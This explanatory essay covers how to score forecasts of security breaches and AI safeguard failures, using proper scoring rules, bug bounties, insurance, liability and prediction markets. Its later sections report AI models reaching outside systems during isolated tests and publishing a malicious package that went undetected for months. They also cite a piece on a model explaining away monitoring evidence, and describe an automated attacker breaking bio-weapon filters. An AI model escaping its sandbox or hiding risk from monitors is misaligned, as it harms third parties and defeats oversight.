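### Scoring ranges

Some forecasts are ranges, such as the number of hours that a red team will need to break in. For these, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend the interval score. With the sign set so that lower is better, the score for a 90% range is

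width of the range + 20 × the distance by which the outcome missed it.

The multiplier of 20 makes the rule proper. Raising the top of the range by an hour adds one point for width and saves 20 points whenever the true time is above the range, so it is worth doing as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The forecaster therefore does best with a 5% chance of a miss at each end, which is what a central 90% range means. For an 80% range, the multiplier is 10.

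Suppose a security chief predicts that a break-in will take 30 to 50 hours, and her deputy predicts 10 to 90. If it takes 40 hours, she scores 20 and he scores 80. If it takes 20 hours, she scores 20 + 20 × 10 = 220, and he still scores 80.

Gneiting and Raftery also compared proper and improper scoring rules on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure whose stated uncertainty was too small. They multiplied that uncertainty by various factors and found which factor scored best under each rule. Under four proper rules, the best factors were between 1.6 and 2.4. Under two improper rules, they were 0.05 and 0.02, so a weather service that used those rules would have rewarded its forecasters for cutting their stated uncertainty, which was already too small, by at least 95%.

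Counting how often ranges contain the outcome isn't enough either. In a simulation, Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods whose ranges all contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest average range scored worse than the standard method, because its ranges shrank to nothing just when the outcome was hardest to predict.

### Calibration and telling cases apart

One number can't tell a security team what it is doing wrong. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who studied rain forecasts, showed in 1973 how to split the average Brier score into parts. Webster, in *Decomposing general scores as simple expectations*, writes the result in a form equivalent to

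average score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the overall share of systems that attackers breach. It measures how hard forecasting is, and the team can't affect it. To calculate the other two parts, an analyst groups the systems by the breach probability the team gave them. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and the group's actual breach rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's breach rate and the overall rate, so it is high when a team can tell weak systems from strong ones.

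In the following example, attackers breach 20 of 100 systems. Teams B and C pick the same 50 systems as the riskier half, and 18 of the breaches happen there.

| Team | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for every system | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| B | 30% for the riskier half, 2% for the rest | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.136 |
| C | 10% for the riskier half, 1% for the rest | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.169 |

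Team A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which systems need attention. Team C knows exactly as much as Team B but gets the worst score because it rates every system as too safe. Its manager could correct most of that error by raising the team's future risk estimates, whereas no such adjustment would help Team A. However, according to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a split calculated from a limited record overstates how good a team's forecasts could become after such a correction. With few systems, some of the apparent resolution is luck.

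### Whether scoring works in practice

Weather forecasting has the best record, but the US Weather Bureau's well-calibrated forecasters also had daily feedback and improving science, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from scoring.

Forecasting tournaments also make it hard to isolate the effect of scoring. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) studied thousands of people who made scored forecasts of world events over three years. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, far less than in most quiz experiments. But the organizers also trained some forecasters and put some in teams, and both helped. Everyone was scored, so the study doesn't show how the same people would have done without scores.

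*Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) reports on a smaller tournament in cybersecurity, which put 43 questions to forecasters on the website Metaculus. Of the 31 yes-or-no questions with a clear answer, 30 turned out "no". The crowd was on the right side of 50% for 28 of them, so answering "no" every time would have been right more often.

Metaculus uses a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better, 0 is the score for saying 50%, and 1 is perfect. The crowd's median forecast averaged 0.43, and a weighted combination that favored people with good records averaged 0.64. Both beat the website's usual results, but a forecaster who had given every question a 10% chance would have scored about 0.75. Nobody knew beforehand that so few of the events would happen, and a flat 10% doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones.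 Still, these forecasters expected too many dramatic cyber events, so their error was not complacency.

*Previous Forecasts*, published by the organizer under the name magoo, lists 12 scored forecasts by panels of security professionals, who erred in both directions. One panel thought a self-spreading attack using the Log4Shell flaw was more likely than not, but none appeared. Another thought a theft of more than $100 million from a cryptocurrency network was less likely than not, but it happened. The panels were predicting what would happen to browsers, software and other companies, so their scores don't measure how well they judged their own defenses.

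### Rare breaches and stand-in questions

When an event is rare, the more accurate forecaster can take a long time to get the better score. NASA's managers would have had a better score than its engineers for the first 24 shuttle flights, under either rule. The same can happen at a company that forecasts once a year whether it will have a serious breach. If the true chance is 5% a year, a team that says 1% will be ahead of a team that says 5% until the first breach, and there is a 60% chance that it will still be ahead after ten years.

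Forecasts of attacks by employees on their own organization are also hard to grade. INFORMS (2016), an association for operations research, notes that proven cases are rare and slow to investigate. Some take years to settle, and courts and prosecutors often withhold much of the information needed for grading until a case is over.

Stand-in questions resolve sooner. A company could ask whether an outside red team will take over its payment system within 40 hours of starting. If it tested each of ten business units every quarter, it would have 40 outcomes a year. In *Risk Forecasting*, magoo gives the example of a team that vaguely suspects intruders are already inside and could state a 47% chance that a week-long search will find one.

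These questions measure something narrower than the risk of a breach. In a simple model,

chance of a breach = chance that a capable attacker tries × chance that the attempt succeeds.

A red team provides evidence only about the second factor. Suppose the company correctly puts that factor at 60% but thinks 2% of such systems face a capable attacker each year, when 20% do. It will estimate its annual risk at 1.2% when the true figure is 12%. It could score excellently on every red-team forecast and still make this mistake. Likewise, a search may find no intruder only because the intruder hid well.

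### When another reward is larger

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is a forecaster's best strategy only if she cares about nothing but her score. Suppose a product manager believes there is a 30% chance that outside testers will find a serious jailbreak within 90 days of launch. The company pays her a scoring bonus of $20,000 × (1 − her Brier score). It also pays her $50,000 for launching on time, but it allows an on-time launch only if she reports a risk of 10% or less.

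| Reported risk | Expected scoring bonus | Launch bonus | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $15,800 | $0 | $15,800 |
| 10% | $15,000 | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| 2% | $14,232 | $50,000 | $64,232 |

Reporting 10% costs her $800 and earns her $50,000. For an honest report to pay her more, the company would have to raise the $20,000 to more than $1.25 million. It would be cheaper to get the forecast from people who gain nothing from the launch.

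An honest warning can also worsen the forecaster's score. If the manager reports 30% and the company fixes the weakness, the testers may find nothing, and her forecast will score worse than a colleague's 2%. The company can avoid this by running the test before it fixes anything and scoring the forecasts against that result.

### Who decides what counts

If an organization decides what counts as a breach, its forecasters can get good scores by predicting its decisions. Suppose 30% of a company's products suffer a serious failure, but its reviewers classify half of the failures as minor. A forecaster who says 15% will then look perfectly calibrated. This can happen without anyone lying, since the reviewers may believe those failures are minor.

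AI companies often have this power. Anthropic helped draft the severity scale for jailbreaks and reviews researchers' reports itself. It also judges its own progress against the dated goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, where it has reported delays and dropped goals as well as successes.

Definitions can change before a forecasting question resolves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. A forecast about crossing "the threshold" could therefore have resolved either way, depending on which definition applied.

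In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi expects leading AI companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. That flexibility may produce sensible decisions, but it makes forecasts of threshold crossings hard to score. A company can keep the flexibility and still have scorable forecasts if an outside judge continues to apply the old definition alongside the new one.

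### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a flaw, so a company that overrates its defenses can lose money. If a company thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will find a universal jailbreak in the next 90 days, it should expect a $1 million bounty to cost it about $10,000. A company that refuses to offer the bounty may be less sure than it says, or it may worry that the prize would attract more attacks.

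An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because bounty hunters may miss what a better-equipped attacker would find. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bounties on the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then had an automated attacker try the same eight questions against three generations of filters. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

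Anthropic judged this comparison itself and has not published the details yet. But the result goes against its interest in one respect, because it implies that the company's earlier bounties understated how far an attacker could get. Bounties also inform the public only if the company lets the hunters speak, which some programs' confidentiality terms forbid.

### Cyber insurance

An insurer loses money when a customer's defenses are worse than the customer claimed, so it has a reason to check them. Insurance also influences what companies buy. *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey by the software company Kaseya in which compliance or insurance requirements prompted clients of IT service providers to spend on security as often as attacks did.

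But insurers' questions can be too crude to reveal overrating. The broker Marsh found that 90% to 100% of its applicants now say they use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, so the answer no longer separates good risks from bad ones. *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* (Hinton, 2026) describes a manufacturer that could have truthfully answered yes, because it required MFA on every account, but still lost £150,000 when an attacker got past the text-message codes it allowed as the second proof.

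Some insurance applicants give false answers. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

The threat of losing cover deters some false answers, but it works least well on the companies that most overrate their defenses. Suppose a false answer saves a company $20,000 in premiums, a breach would cost $1 million, and the insurer would detect the lie and refuse the claim half the time. A company that puts its chance of a breach at 5% expects the lie to cost $25,000, which is more than it saves. A company that wrongly puts its chance at 1% expects the lie to cost only $5,000, so it still expects to gain by lying.

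Insurers also struggle to price the risk. *Security Posture-Based Incident Forecasting*, a paper for insurance actuaries, calls the ability to quantify an organization's breach risk "frustratingly low". AI-enabled threats also complicate coverage. Hinton (2026) reports in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the insurer AXA XL listed a deepfake payment fraud and an AI-related data breach among losses that different policies might cover. A company may not know whether any of its policies will pay until it makes a claim.

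### Liability and warranties

Liability can make an AI company pay for harm that other people would otherwise bear. A company that expects to pay for every failure has a financial reason to estimate its failure rate correctly. The settlements with American defense contractors show that false self-ratings can be expensive, but not that the threat of a lawsuit makes other companies' ratings more accurate.

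A lawsuit also requires someone to discover the failure. In 2026, Anthropic's models reached outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, Anthropic reported that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. In another incident, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies examining the package. Misuse by customers can go unnoticed in the same way, although these incidents were accidents in testing.

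Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, asks whether liability insurance would cover lawsuits over unauthorized access by a company's AI agents. If it does, the company pays less for its own misjudgment unless the insurer charges it more. Liability may even discourage companies from writing down forecasts, just as it may discourage them from acknowledging jailbreak reports.

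A seller that offers a warranty chooses to accept some of the loss. The American security company CrowdStrike, for example, has offered customers of one of its services a warranty of up to $1 million against breaches. If a seller puts the chance of a full $1 million payout at 0.5% a year, the expected annual cost is $5,000 per customer, compared with $100,000 if it puts the chance at 10%. A generous warranty is therefore a sign of confidence, but a seller can limit its risk with exclusions, and a large breach can cost far more than $1 million. There is little public evidence on whether companies that offer warranties judge their products more accurately than those that don't.

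### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a red team breaks in and it trades at 30 cents, the price implies a roughly 30% chance of a break-in. An engineer who knows of a weakness can profit by buying the contract, without having to persuade a manager.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company. The markets forecast better than the companies' experts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower. But Google's market was too optimistic about Google. More experienced traders bet against this bias, and it tended to shrink over time. A market may therefore reduce a company's tendency to overrate itself, though its early prices still reflect that tendency.

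A market on one company's defenses would have few informed traders, and some of them could cause the breach they had bet on. It would also need reliable data to settle the contracts. Brooks and colleagues had to leave six of their 43 questions unresolved, several because security companies had stopped publishing the relevant statistic. Their answer to whether such markets can help cybersecurity was a tentative "maybe".

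### Questions that never resolve

Some questions have no outcome to score, such as whether a company's monitoring would have caught a careful intruder last year. The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method for these in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share who gave it / average share that people predicted),

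using the geometric average. People also earn points for accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose 40% of a security department say the intruder would have got through, but on average people predicted that only 20% would say so. Anyone who gave that answer earns ln(40/20) = 0.69. The other 60% say the intruder would have been stopped, but people predicted 80%, so they each earn ln(60/80) = −0.29. Prelec argues that honest answers should score best because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone with doubts therefore expects doubt to be more common than the group predicts, so she should expect her best score from stating it.

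*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) reports a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists that used the method. The researchers promised some of them larger donations to charity for more truthful answers, as measured by Prelec's score. Of those, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since few people would falsely confess to fraud.

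The method would be useful where staff know about weaknesses but hesitate to report them. However, it rewards sincere answers even when they are wrong, so if everyone in the department believes in a defense that doesn't work, the truth serum's results will reflect that mistaken belief.

### Published forecasts of a company's own safeguards

No security team or AI company appears to publish scored forecasts of how well its own safeguards will hold. The research firm Cyentia comes close by publicly comparing its forecasts of security incidents with what happened, but it forecasts incidents at other organizations. Cyentia acknowledges in *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* that its model missed a steep rise that began in mid-2022. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic also came close when they checked forecasts of rare harmful outputs against measurements, but they did so to study prediction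 methods rather than to keep a public record of how well the safeguards on Anthropic's products perform.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, argued that companies' safety frameworks almost never addressed the chance that their protections would prove inadequate. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". That is a good reason not to offer a guarantee, but a company can still give a probability, such as a 60% chance that its filters will last a month.

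Anthropic publishes overall risk ratings in words. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) called the risk from its models in the production of known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, the company raised its rating for that period to "low" after discovering that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse.

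Few companies correct a published self-assessment so openly, and the correction is good evidence that the February rating was too favorable. But nobody can say by how much, because "very low" and "low" have no stated probabilities. Anthropic also made the correction itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of these reports but had not done so as of August.
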